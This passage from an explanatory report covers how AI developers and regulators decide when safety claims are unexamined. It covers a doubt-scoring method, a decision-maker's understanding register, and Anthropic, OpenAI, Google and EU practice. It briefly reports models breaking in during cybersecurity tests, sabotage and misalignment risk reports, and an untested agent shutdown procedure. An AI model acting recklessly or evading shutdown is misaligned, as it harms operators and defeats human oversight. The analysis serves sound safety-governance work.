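The team should therefore investigate detection first. Impact hardly affects this result, since the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81 without it. Barrett and colleagues note that the impact figures are much smaller than the probabilities, and advise teams to check how sensitive the ranking is to the weights.

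Barrett and colleagues expect a team with few resources to give effort more weight, but changing w₃ doesn't affect the ranking because it divides every score by the same amount. Adding probability to impact also lets trivial doubts rank first. A doubt about the user manual with a probability of 0.9, no impact and an effort of 0.3 would score 3.0 and rank above both of Barrett and colleagues' doubts. A decision-maker could avoid this by multiplying the chance that a test changes the decision by what the change would save, then comparing the result with the cost of the test.

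To calculate the score, the company also has to assign a probability to a claim that nobody has examined. If it enters 0.5 for the doubt that D fails and 0.1 for the effort of a drill, the score is at least 5 and the drill ranks first. An engineer who is sure that D works might enter 0.05 instead of 0.5. If the doubt also has little or no impact, the score drops to about 0.5, and the drill ranks below both doubts in the table.

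### Recording what the decision-maker does not understand

The person who approves a release may not understand the evidence behind it, even when the evidence is good. In their August 2026 paper, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that decision-makers write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small assurance case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. One part is a register of what they do not understand. For each entry, the decision-maker answers two questions:

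- Do I understand this fully, partially, only in its role in the case, or not at all?
- Does my decision depend on understanding it?

A decision-maker can leave a claim unexamined if the decision doesn't depend on it. For example, an executive may need only the result of an evaluation, without knowing how it works internally. If the decision does depend on the claim, the executive has to examine it, rely on someone else's understanding with a stated reason for trusting them, or decline to decide.

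The register cannot replace a record of untested claims. In the case of the shutdown procedure, an executive could understand exactly how D is supposed to work and honestly write "fully", although nobody has run it. Relying on the engineers would not help, because they don't know whether it works either. The register is more useful against failures like QinetiQ's approval of Nimrod reports it had not read. If QinetiQ had been required to explain why it trusted the authors, it would at least have had to admit that it was trusting them.

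People can record only the gaps they have noticed, so Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest going through each part of the case with a fixed list of prompts, as engineers do when searching for hazards. They also treat a decision-maker's unease as a reason to investigate further. If the unease remains after investigation, it becomes a formal doubt about the case. They have designed tests of whether a decision-maker understands a case, but have not yet given them to anyone.

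### Anthropic's stricter safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it had reached a dangerous level of capability. The company's policy set thresholds for abilities such as helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it required stricter safeguards for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be far enough below them. This rule put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic had introduced it in October 2024, when it replaced a fixed set of tests with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

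Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them. The safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model. Anthropic described the decision as a precaution that its policy allowed, although the rule's wording seems to have required it. The company said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

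This response avoids a choice between releasing the model as if it were harmless and not releasing it at all. It was possible because Anthropic had started preparing the safeguards early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began the work when an earlier model did not require them but future ones looked likely to. The coding agent's developer could similarly install a separate, tested way to cut the agent's power before it finds out whether D works.

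A precaution helps only where it operates, so its coverage is another claim to check. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, eleven months after Anthropic adopted them.

Precautions also have drawbacks. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because harmless and harmful research can look alike. Biologists lost a useful tool, but people in other fields could use the model. When an unresolved claim concerns only one subject, blocking that subject takes less away from users than holding back the whole model.

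### How Anthropic now reports open findings

Anthropic's current policy is less strict about the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, the requirement for a "strong argument" that a model is safe has been mainly a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic does not commit to meeting it unconditionally, but will delay development to do so in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. Otherwise, its risk reports must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic can therefore release a model while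 a safety claim is still unexamined if its executives judge the remaining risk worth taking.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy required only for models above the threshold.

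METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined a different argument from the same month, that the risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. It found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion, which leaves open whether the risk is low. Reviewers should reach this verdict when a claim may be true but the evidence does not establish it.

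Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, words its open findings in several ways:

| Question | Anthropic's answer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons? | Hard to say with full confidence | Treated it as capable and applied matching safeguards |
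| Can it replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones? | No, "with some uncertainty" | Applied extra biology safeguards anyway |
| Does its skill at influence campaigns reach the level of concern for harmful manipulation? | "Inconclusive" | The summary gives no next step |
| How likely is catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour? | "Low", previously "very low" | Raised the risk level because of "increased uncertainty" |

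The answer about known weapons is the clearest for a decision-maker because it records that the question is open and what Anthropic did about it. The "inconclusive" result is harder to use. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range of concern, but the test had become too easy to show differences between models, and it used simulated people as targets. Repeating the test would add almost nothing, so Anthropic needs a better one.

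The risk level rose from "very low" to "low" after the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Those incidents were evidence of reckless behaviour and also showed that Anthropic knew less about its models than it had thought. A single risk level combines these two problems, so a decision-maker who sees only "low" cannot tell whether to ask for a fix or for more investigation.

### OpenAI, Google and the European code

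OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards for models that reach a "High" level of capability. In July 2025 the company applied them to ChatGPT agent, treating it as High in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. As with Opus 4, uncertainty led to stronger safeguards rather than a refusal to release.

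Google's framework treats models below its critical capability levels as acceptable, so it matters what Google does when no one is sure whether a model has reached one. Google uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. When Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off such an alert for chemical and biological risks in August 2025, Google added safeguards while it continued to study whether the model had reached the level.

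The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they are meeting binding duties under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must decide in advance what level of each serious risk they will accept. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that their tests missed some of what a model can do, and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model.

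This puts the burden of proof on the developer without treating every unknown as a known danger. But developers set their own criteria and margins, so two companies with the same untested shutdown procedure could both follow the code and reach opposite decisions.
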